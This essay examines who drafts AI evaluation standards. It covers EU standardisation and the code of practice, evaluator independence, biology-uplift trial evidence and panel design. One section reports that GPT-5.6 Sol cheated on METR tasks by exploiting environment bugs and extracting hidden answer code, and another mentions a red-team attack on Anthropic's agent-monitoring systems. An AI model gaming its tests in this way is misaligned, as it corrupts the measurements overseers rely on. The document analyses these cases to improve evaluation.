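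In October 2025 the boards that oversee CEN and CENELEC took what they called exceptional measures. They asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group of "already-active experts" to finish six of the most delayed drafts. CEN and CENELEC said the working groups would then receive the drafts "for information and final comments", before the usual public enquiry. If national bodies approved a draft at the enquiry stage, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without a final vote.

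There are good reasons to let a few experienced people finish a late document. A group of 200 can't write a paragraph together, newcomers need time to learn the procedure, and a small group can make the six standards consistent with one another. But ETUC complained in its presentation that only "professional" standardisers could afford to take part, and a group chosen for how active its members have been is likely to have the same problem.

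Experts outside the small group won't see each draft until its scope is hard to change, and the shortened procedure makes changing it harder. If a draft passes the public enquiry and skips the final vote, the committee will deal with the comments in the next version. The version that companies first use to comply with the law could then omit a hazard raised during the enquiry, even if everyone agrees that it should be included.

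The standards bodies say they consulted the four stakeholder organisations before the decision, and that the arrangement is temporary. Some working group experts objected, and the committee's chair prepared a plan that took their concerns into account. Outside review may also come earlier than usual, because the Commission said it would assess each requested standard before it goes to public enquiry. EN 18286 was already close to completion and apparently had a final vote after all.

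An investigator would need the names and employers of the small group's members, and the six drafts from before and after its work, to judge whether it narrowed the assumptions. The group's membership would matter little if the group mostly tidied definitions and cross-references, but would deserve much closer attention if it removed hazards or relaxed pass marks.

### A code with independent chairs

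JTC 21's standards cover high-risk AI systems. For general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks, the EU first turned to a voluntary code of practice. Commission guidelines define such models as those that can generate language and took more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations to train. The threshold rests on the assumption that the amount of computation used in training indicates how widely a model can be used.

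Independent experts drafted the code, with contributions from companies and other interested groups. The chairs and vice-chairs included AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, former European Parliament member Marietje Schaake and several academics. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part. The first draft appeared in November 2024 and the final code on 10 July 2025. The Commission and a board of member states' representatives accepted it as an adequate way for companies to demonstrate compliance, and major model developers began to sign.

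This arrangement separates the people who write the rules from those who must follow them. The code's chairs could listen to the companies and then decide for themselves what to write, whereas in JTC 21 an engineer can help draft a requirement that will bind her employer.

Corporate Europe Observatory was nevertheless more critical of the code than of the standards. It objected that model developers would develop the content with the chairs in workshops closed to other participants. The developers know their models best, so the chairs had reason to question them closely. But if a developer said there that a proposed test was impractical, the excluded participants could not dispute it on the spot. The criticism dates from early in the drafting, so it can't establish how much the companies changed the code. Comparing the successive drafts with the companies' written comments would be better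 evidence.

The companies also have influence after a voluntary code is published, because they can refuse to sign it. Even a fully independent group of drafters may avoid a requirement that would drive away a major developer if the group wants wide support. The pressure is slightly different with a harmonised standard, since a company that ignores it must prove in some other way that it complies with the law.

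The Ombudsman opened a separate inquiry into the code on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act* (2026). The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* lists it among three open inquiries into AI. The inquiry concerns possible differences between the code and the Commission's guidelines, including over the reporting of energy use, and whether the Commission should give the code general validity across the EU. It concerns who wrote the code only indirectly.

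### Government institutes and company thresholds

Some evaluation criteria come from organisations that do not need a committee's agreement. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute are government bodies that test advanced models. Their staff decide which dangerous tasks to include, how much help to give the model and what counts as success. They do not work for the companies whose models they test, but they usually need those companies' cooperation to examine a model before its release. A government can also change an institute's priorities, as successive US administrations changed the membership of the committee on air pollution.

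Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have written thresholds that determine when a capability of their own models is dangerous enough to require stronger safeguards. Their staff can test models that outsiders have never seen and revise a threshold much faster than a standards body could. But they also know what a stricter threshold would cost their employer, and they may share its view of which dangers are realistic.

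Such internal rules can enter public standards during drafting. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standards work, told Corporate Europe Observatory that drafting often begins with an empty page and an open call for contributions. Companies that already have an internal policy can submit it and set the terms of the discussion. They then have less to change if the final standard resembles what they already do. A consumer group that wants a different test would have to write its own or argue against the text already submitted.

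## Who should draft AI evaluation standards

A company that submits its own test to a standards committee also submits the scoring decisions behind it. These decisions can change a result enormously. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, found this when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 (METR, 2026).

### One model, three scores

METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model has an even chance of completing. It measures length by how long the task would take a person. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which by METR's definition means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

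METR estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures, which is its usual practice. The estimate rose to 71 hours when it discarded those attempts, and to more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR regards none of these figures as a robust measurement.

The gap arises from how the evaluator counts cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks, solves five honestly, cheats on three and fails two. Its success rate is 50 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 71 per cent if the evaluator discards those three tasks, and 80 per cent if cheating counts as success. The effect can be much larger on a time horizon, the task length at which the model's success rate falls to half, because it depends largely on a small number of long tasks. When METR discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating attempts, it had no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

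A standard that required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 24 hours would exempt GPT-5.6 Sol under METR's usual rule but cover it under either alternative. Which rule is right depends on the purpose of the test. A customer who wants to know how much programming the model can do without cheating should count cheating as failure. But someone worried about models breaking out of restricted systems could reasonably treat a successful exploit as evidence of a dangerous skill. A panel made up only of software engineers might adopt the customer's rule without discussing the security purpose.

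### A laboratory test of an assumption

Many biological risk tests ask a model difficult questions about laboratory work. A panel that treats good answers as a sign that the model could help a beginner make a virus is assuming that beginners can turn written information into practical laboratory skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption with a randomised trial.

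Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave 77 of them access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received safety training and a short course on using AI models, but nobody taught them the laboratory techniques. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

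Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI access made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

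The trial is good evidence that high benchmark scores can exaggerate how much a model helps beginners, but much weaker evidence that the models were safe. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also used mid-2025 models, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and later models may help more. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

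Expert opinion would have been a poor substitute for the trial. A group of specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The researchers had also expected growing cells to be harder for beginners than it was. People who teach beginners might have made better predictions than experienced practitioners, but the trial did not compare them.

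### Matching the developer to the test

In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues compare four arrangements and argue that no single kind of organisation should develop every test.

| Who develops the evaluation | Main advantages | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| A government AI safety institute | Independence, security, access to classified information | Expensive; does little to build up other evaluators |
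| An institute working with hired experts | Specialist skill, access to classified information, easier oversight | Expensive; takes effort to coordinate |
| Outside groups with grants | Room to experiment, several groups can repeat the work | Less quality control and public accountability |
| An AI company | Skill, low cost | Conflict of interest, less oversight |

Their nine criteria for choosing a test's developer include the expertise the test requires, the secrecy of the information, the urgency of the risk, the cost, and how much access to the model the developer needs. A public body would first identify who is able to develop the test, then ask which of those candidates would be fastest, whether they are independent enough given the danger, and whether anyone could tell if their test was bad.

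Thurnherr and colleagues favour government institutes for developing tests of whether a model can give detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, because the work may need classified information and deep access to the model. For studies that measure how much a model helps human volunteers, they would fund several outside groups and perhaps also require companies to develop tests that a public body can verify.

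It matters less that a company wrote a test if a public body can recognise a bad one. A technician can check whether a test runs properly and gives the same score twice, but not whether a novice working alone is the right threat to test for. A company's influence over that assumption could therefore remain even after a technically thorough review.

Some contributors to the proposal also have an interest in its adoption, because they work for Apollo Research and SecureBio, evaluation organisations that could receive the grants it recommends. However, the memo says that not every author agrees with every point.

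*Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar division of labour, based on how nine regulated industries evaluate compliance. It recommends that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private evaluators under public supervision could handle security audits and tests that use only a model's inputs and outputs. The paper argues for public involvement because the risks are high, the information is sensitive and companies' safety claims are expensive to check. It estimates that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff for this, as in nuclear safety.

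But a public body without company ties can still give in to political pressure or keep a bad assumption, as the American air pollution committee and the British fire guidance showed. Thurnherr and colleagues add that an institute could become a "single point of failure" if its government cut its budget. Funding several groups reduces that risk, provided they don't all copy the institute's assumptions.

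### The case for drafting by developers

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) shows why a panel needs people who know the models well. A model's score depends partly on how much computation the evaluator allows and on the "harness", the software that gives the model tools, tracks its work and lets it retry after a mistake. When Britain's AI Security Institute raised the computation limit in a hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small units of text that a model processes), performance improved by up to 59 per cent and was still rising. A panel that set a low limit could mistake a capable model for a weak one.

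Developers discover such effects early because they use their models constantly. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), most expertise in the safety of the most advanced models is inside the companies that build them. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, accordingly presents outside assessments, "where appropriate", as a complement to its members' internal teams.

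OpenAI recommends drawing out the strongest credible performance when the aim is to measure what a model can do. Simple self-interest doesn't explain this advice, because a company that wanted its models to look harmless would favour weak tests. However, high scores also help to sell a model, and OpenAI suggests its own software, Codex, as one possible common setup for comparing coding systems. A setup that one company designed around its own models could put a competitor's models at a disadvantage.

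The best objection to letting developers write the draft is that knowing how to get a high score from a model is different from knowing which scores are dangerous. OpenAI's engineers may be the right people to choose a token limit, but they have no special knowledge of how beginners learn laboratory work. The science of testing is also unsettled, even among insiders. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that both AI companies and outside evaluators acknowledge that testing is far from sufficient to ensure that systems always behave as people intend.

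A public body can write the first draft of a standard and still leave the important choices to others. NIST, the US government's standards institute, proposed a preliminary draft of an AI testing standard that would provide a general framework and avoid detailed methods. It expected to have no more influence over the finished standard than an ordinary contributor to a national delegation. *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, recommended that the draft draw on the forum's own technical reports, among other practices. If the framework does not specify how to score cheating or refusals, company practice may determine the scoring.

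### Can evaluators close to the companies be independent?

Having outside evaluators draft the standards may not bring in different views. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) points out that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with company staff. The two groups often share social networks and ideas about which AI risks matter, which could create a "monoculture". Banning company payments would not solve this problem of correlated error.

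Kalkar and colleagues also think the focus on catastrophe reflects the developers' agenda. They cite a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of a disaster that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. An AI system that wrongly denied benefits to thousands of people might never reach that threshold. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluation teams to include experts on the settings where people use AI and, where relevant, members of the affected communities.

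Evaluators have proposed rules for their own independence. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks companies to use evaluators that they do not own, govern or have other significant business with. It also asks companies to bring in several organisations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements.

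The forum had also written a longer standard, AEF-1, so evaluators drafted the rules others would use to judge evaluators' independence. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, found several gaps in it. AEF-1's checklist covers whether evaluators are also working for the company they are testing or a direct competitor, but not whether they recently left one or are discussing a job there. The journal *PNAS* asks about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

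Bak-Coleman gives the example of METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. One evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the report still gave "No" as the answer to the question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman links to the disclosures in METR's report, so METR apparently made the talks public. He does not show that the talks changed the assessment.

He also observes that AEF-1's 39 references are nearly all about AI and that the document does not draw on the large literature on conflicts of interest. A specialist in medical research ethics on the drafting panel would probably have asked about recent jobs, because medical journals have long done so. The omission could therefore reflect the panel's narrow range of expertise, but it could also reflect self-interest, since a stricter rule would have exposed more of the evaluators' own ties.

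In the evaluators' defence, close cooperation with AI developers has produced findings that outsiders could hardly have made. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes how one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. But when METR and Redwood Research investigated an incident at OpenAI, they had only six days on site and could not query the model involved.

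Access also depends on what *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls "company goodwill". In the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI had the legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information. METR reports that OpenAI's review did not change the conclusions, but warns the public against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

These arguments are easier to reconcile if drafting and testing are separate jobs. An evaluator may need weeks of access to a company to find a fault in its monitoring, but a panel can decide how to score cheating without that access. A drafting panel can therefore have stricter rules on members' ties to companies than an evaluation team does, and it can ask people with access to give evidence. On balance, the arguments favour a public body that appoints an independent panel to set the criteria, while several outside groups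 and the companies contribute tests.

### The missing evidence about panels

No published study appears to link a panel's make-up to the quality of an AI evaluation, so arguments for any particular panel rely on theory and on evidence from other fields.

The work closest to this question, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), examines who controls evaluations. It covers 12 African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by an international network of government institutes. In a 2025 exercise, Kenya's institute created tasks about fraud and phishing and prepared test data in Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise and its main testing, and no record shows that Kenya ran a model.

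Adan and colleagues distinguish between contributing tasks and deciding the framework, which includes what counts as harm and how to score it. A list of participants would show that Kenya took part, but not who chose the scoring rules. The distinction matters more as institutes begin to write guidance together. The ten-member network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), has published a best-practice document. Adan and colleagues' study records who held authority, but not whether the tests were good.

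Researchers could use a laboratory trial to fill the gap. Before the results were known, they could randomly assign experts to narrow and broad panels, give them the same information and ask each panel to predict the trial's completion rates. They could then see which kind of panel predicted more accurately. This would measure the panels' understanding of users and models, but not their judgment about how much risk society should accept.

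### A panel for biological risk tests

Suppose a public body wants a standard for testing whether an AI model helps people make a dangerous virus. Its panel has to settle at least four assumptions.

| Assumption | A possible choice | Who might contest it, and why |
|---|---|---|
| User | A beginner working alone | A biosecurity analyst, because a trained biologist or a team might gain more |
| Baseline | Internet search without AI | A researcher who studies technology use, because ordinary search now includes AI answers |
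| Success criterion | Finishing the whole procedure | A laboratory teacher, because partial progress may matter when few people finish |
| Refusals | Count them as failure to help | A security tester, because an attacker may find a way around them |

The choice of user affects both the level of risk and who the result applies to. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can spot a model's mistakes and ask better follow-up questions, while beginners may not recognise a wrong answer. A result for beginners therefore can't replace a result for trained biologists.

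The baseline is awkward because it keeps changing. Hong and colleagues had to block AI summaries in search engines to create a group without AI. A panel could instead compare each new model with its predecessor, but this can hide a gradual rise in the success rate. If 5 per cent of people succeed with internet search alone, and successive models raise the figure to 8, 11 and 14 per cent, every model passes a rule that allows an increase of up to 4 points per model, even though the last is 9 points above internet search alone.

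In the actual trial, the verdict depended on the success criterion. AI access made no detectable difference to completion of the core tasks. But among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80 per cent of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63 per cent of the internet group, a statistically significant difference. A panel that chose its criterion after seeing these figures could support either conclusion, so it should choose beforehand.

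Refusals can change a score just as much. If a model refuses 40 of 100 questions and answers 45 of the other 60 correctly, it scores 45 per cent when refusals count as wrong answers and 75 per cent when the evaluator leaves them out. The lower score may reflect how often an ordinary user would get a correct answer. To find out what an attacker could get, the panel also needs a test with the safeguards off, as in the laboratory trial, or one in which experts try to get past the safeguards.

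A statistician would raise a fifth issue, the burden of proof. If the standard required extra safeguards only after a trial found a statistically significant increase in success, a trial as weak as this one would have an almost two-thirds chance of missing a model that doubled the odds of success. The panel could instead require the company to show that any increase was below a stated limit. The pooled estimate's interval ran up to 2.62, so the mid-2025 models would pass a limit of three times the baseline success rate but fail a limit of two.

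### Seats and ties

Seven voting members could cover these disputes: a virologist, a laboratory teacher, a biosecurity analyst, a trial statistician, a researcher who studies how people use AI, a security tester and a public health official. Engineers from AI companies would comment on the drafts and explain how to get the best performance from a model, but they would not vote. Bak-Coleman cites a similar rule that American heart associations use for their guidelines, under which a panellist with a relevant company tie may join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects.

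Some ties are strong enough to rule out a vote:

- a current job or consulting contract with an AI developer
- shares in a developer
- talks about a future job with one
- dependence on one developer for much of an evaluation organisation's income

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) identifies reliance on a single client, shares and later jobs as threats to an assessor's judgment. A standards panel should exclude people with such ties to any developer whose models the standard would bind, because its work affects more than one company. A rule that covered only ties to the company under test would miss a member who owned shares in its competitor.

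Members could keep their votes if they disclosed weaker ties, such as a job that ended within the past four years, a research grant or a relative who works for a developer. Ties outside the AI industry matter too. A biosecurity analyst may find it easier to raise money if the danger looks serious, which could bias her towards a stricter test.

Hong and colleagues' trial is an example of useful disclosure. The Frontier Model Forum helped pay for it and had a representative on the advisory board, which approved publication. The researchers report this and add that funders commented on the design but had no authority over it. Readers therefore know to ask whether the funders' comments changed anything, though they can't tell from the disclosure alone.

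### Breadth, independence, secrecy and speed

Strict conflict-of-interest rules can leave too few people to fill a panel. Suppose a country needs seven panelists and has 60 qualified experts, of whom 24 have had no ties to an AI developer in the past four years. If a third of those 24 have security clearance, and half of the cleared experts have time to serve, only four are available. If the rules instead let experts with past ties serve as long as they disclose them, and 45 are eligible, seven or eight are available at the same rates. That is barely enough to fill the panel, and probably not with the right mix of disciplines.

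Requiring clearance for fewer seats would help more. Thurnherr and colleagues point out that much of the work on biological evaluations does not need classified information. An open panel could choose the assumed user, the baseline, the success criterion and how to treat refusals, while a small cleared group wrote any sensitive questions. Some questions would have to stay secret even if they posed no security risk, because a company could train its model on published questions and raise the score without making the model more capable.

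Keeping the questions secret prevents outsiders from checking them. If three virologists from one institute wrote them all, even a broad open panel couldn't correct their shared mistakes. A second cleared group from another institution could review the questions without seeing the first group's reasons, but this would require more experts from the same small pool.

An eight-week laboratory trial is also too slow to require for every model update. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. Two of the companies released new models while it was still running. A standard could instead require quick question-based tests for each release and an occasional trial to check whether the test scores still predict what people can do.

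A company may be the only organisation able to supply a test immediately, and Thurnherr and colleagues accept that urgency can outweigh other criteria. The public body could adopt the company's test with a fixed expiry date while the independent panel works on a replacement.
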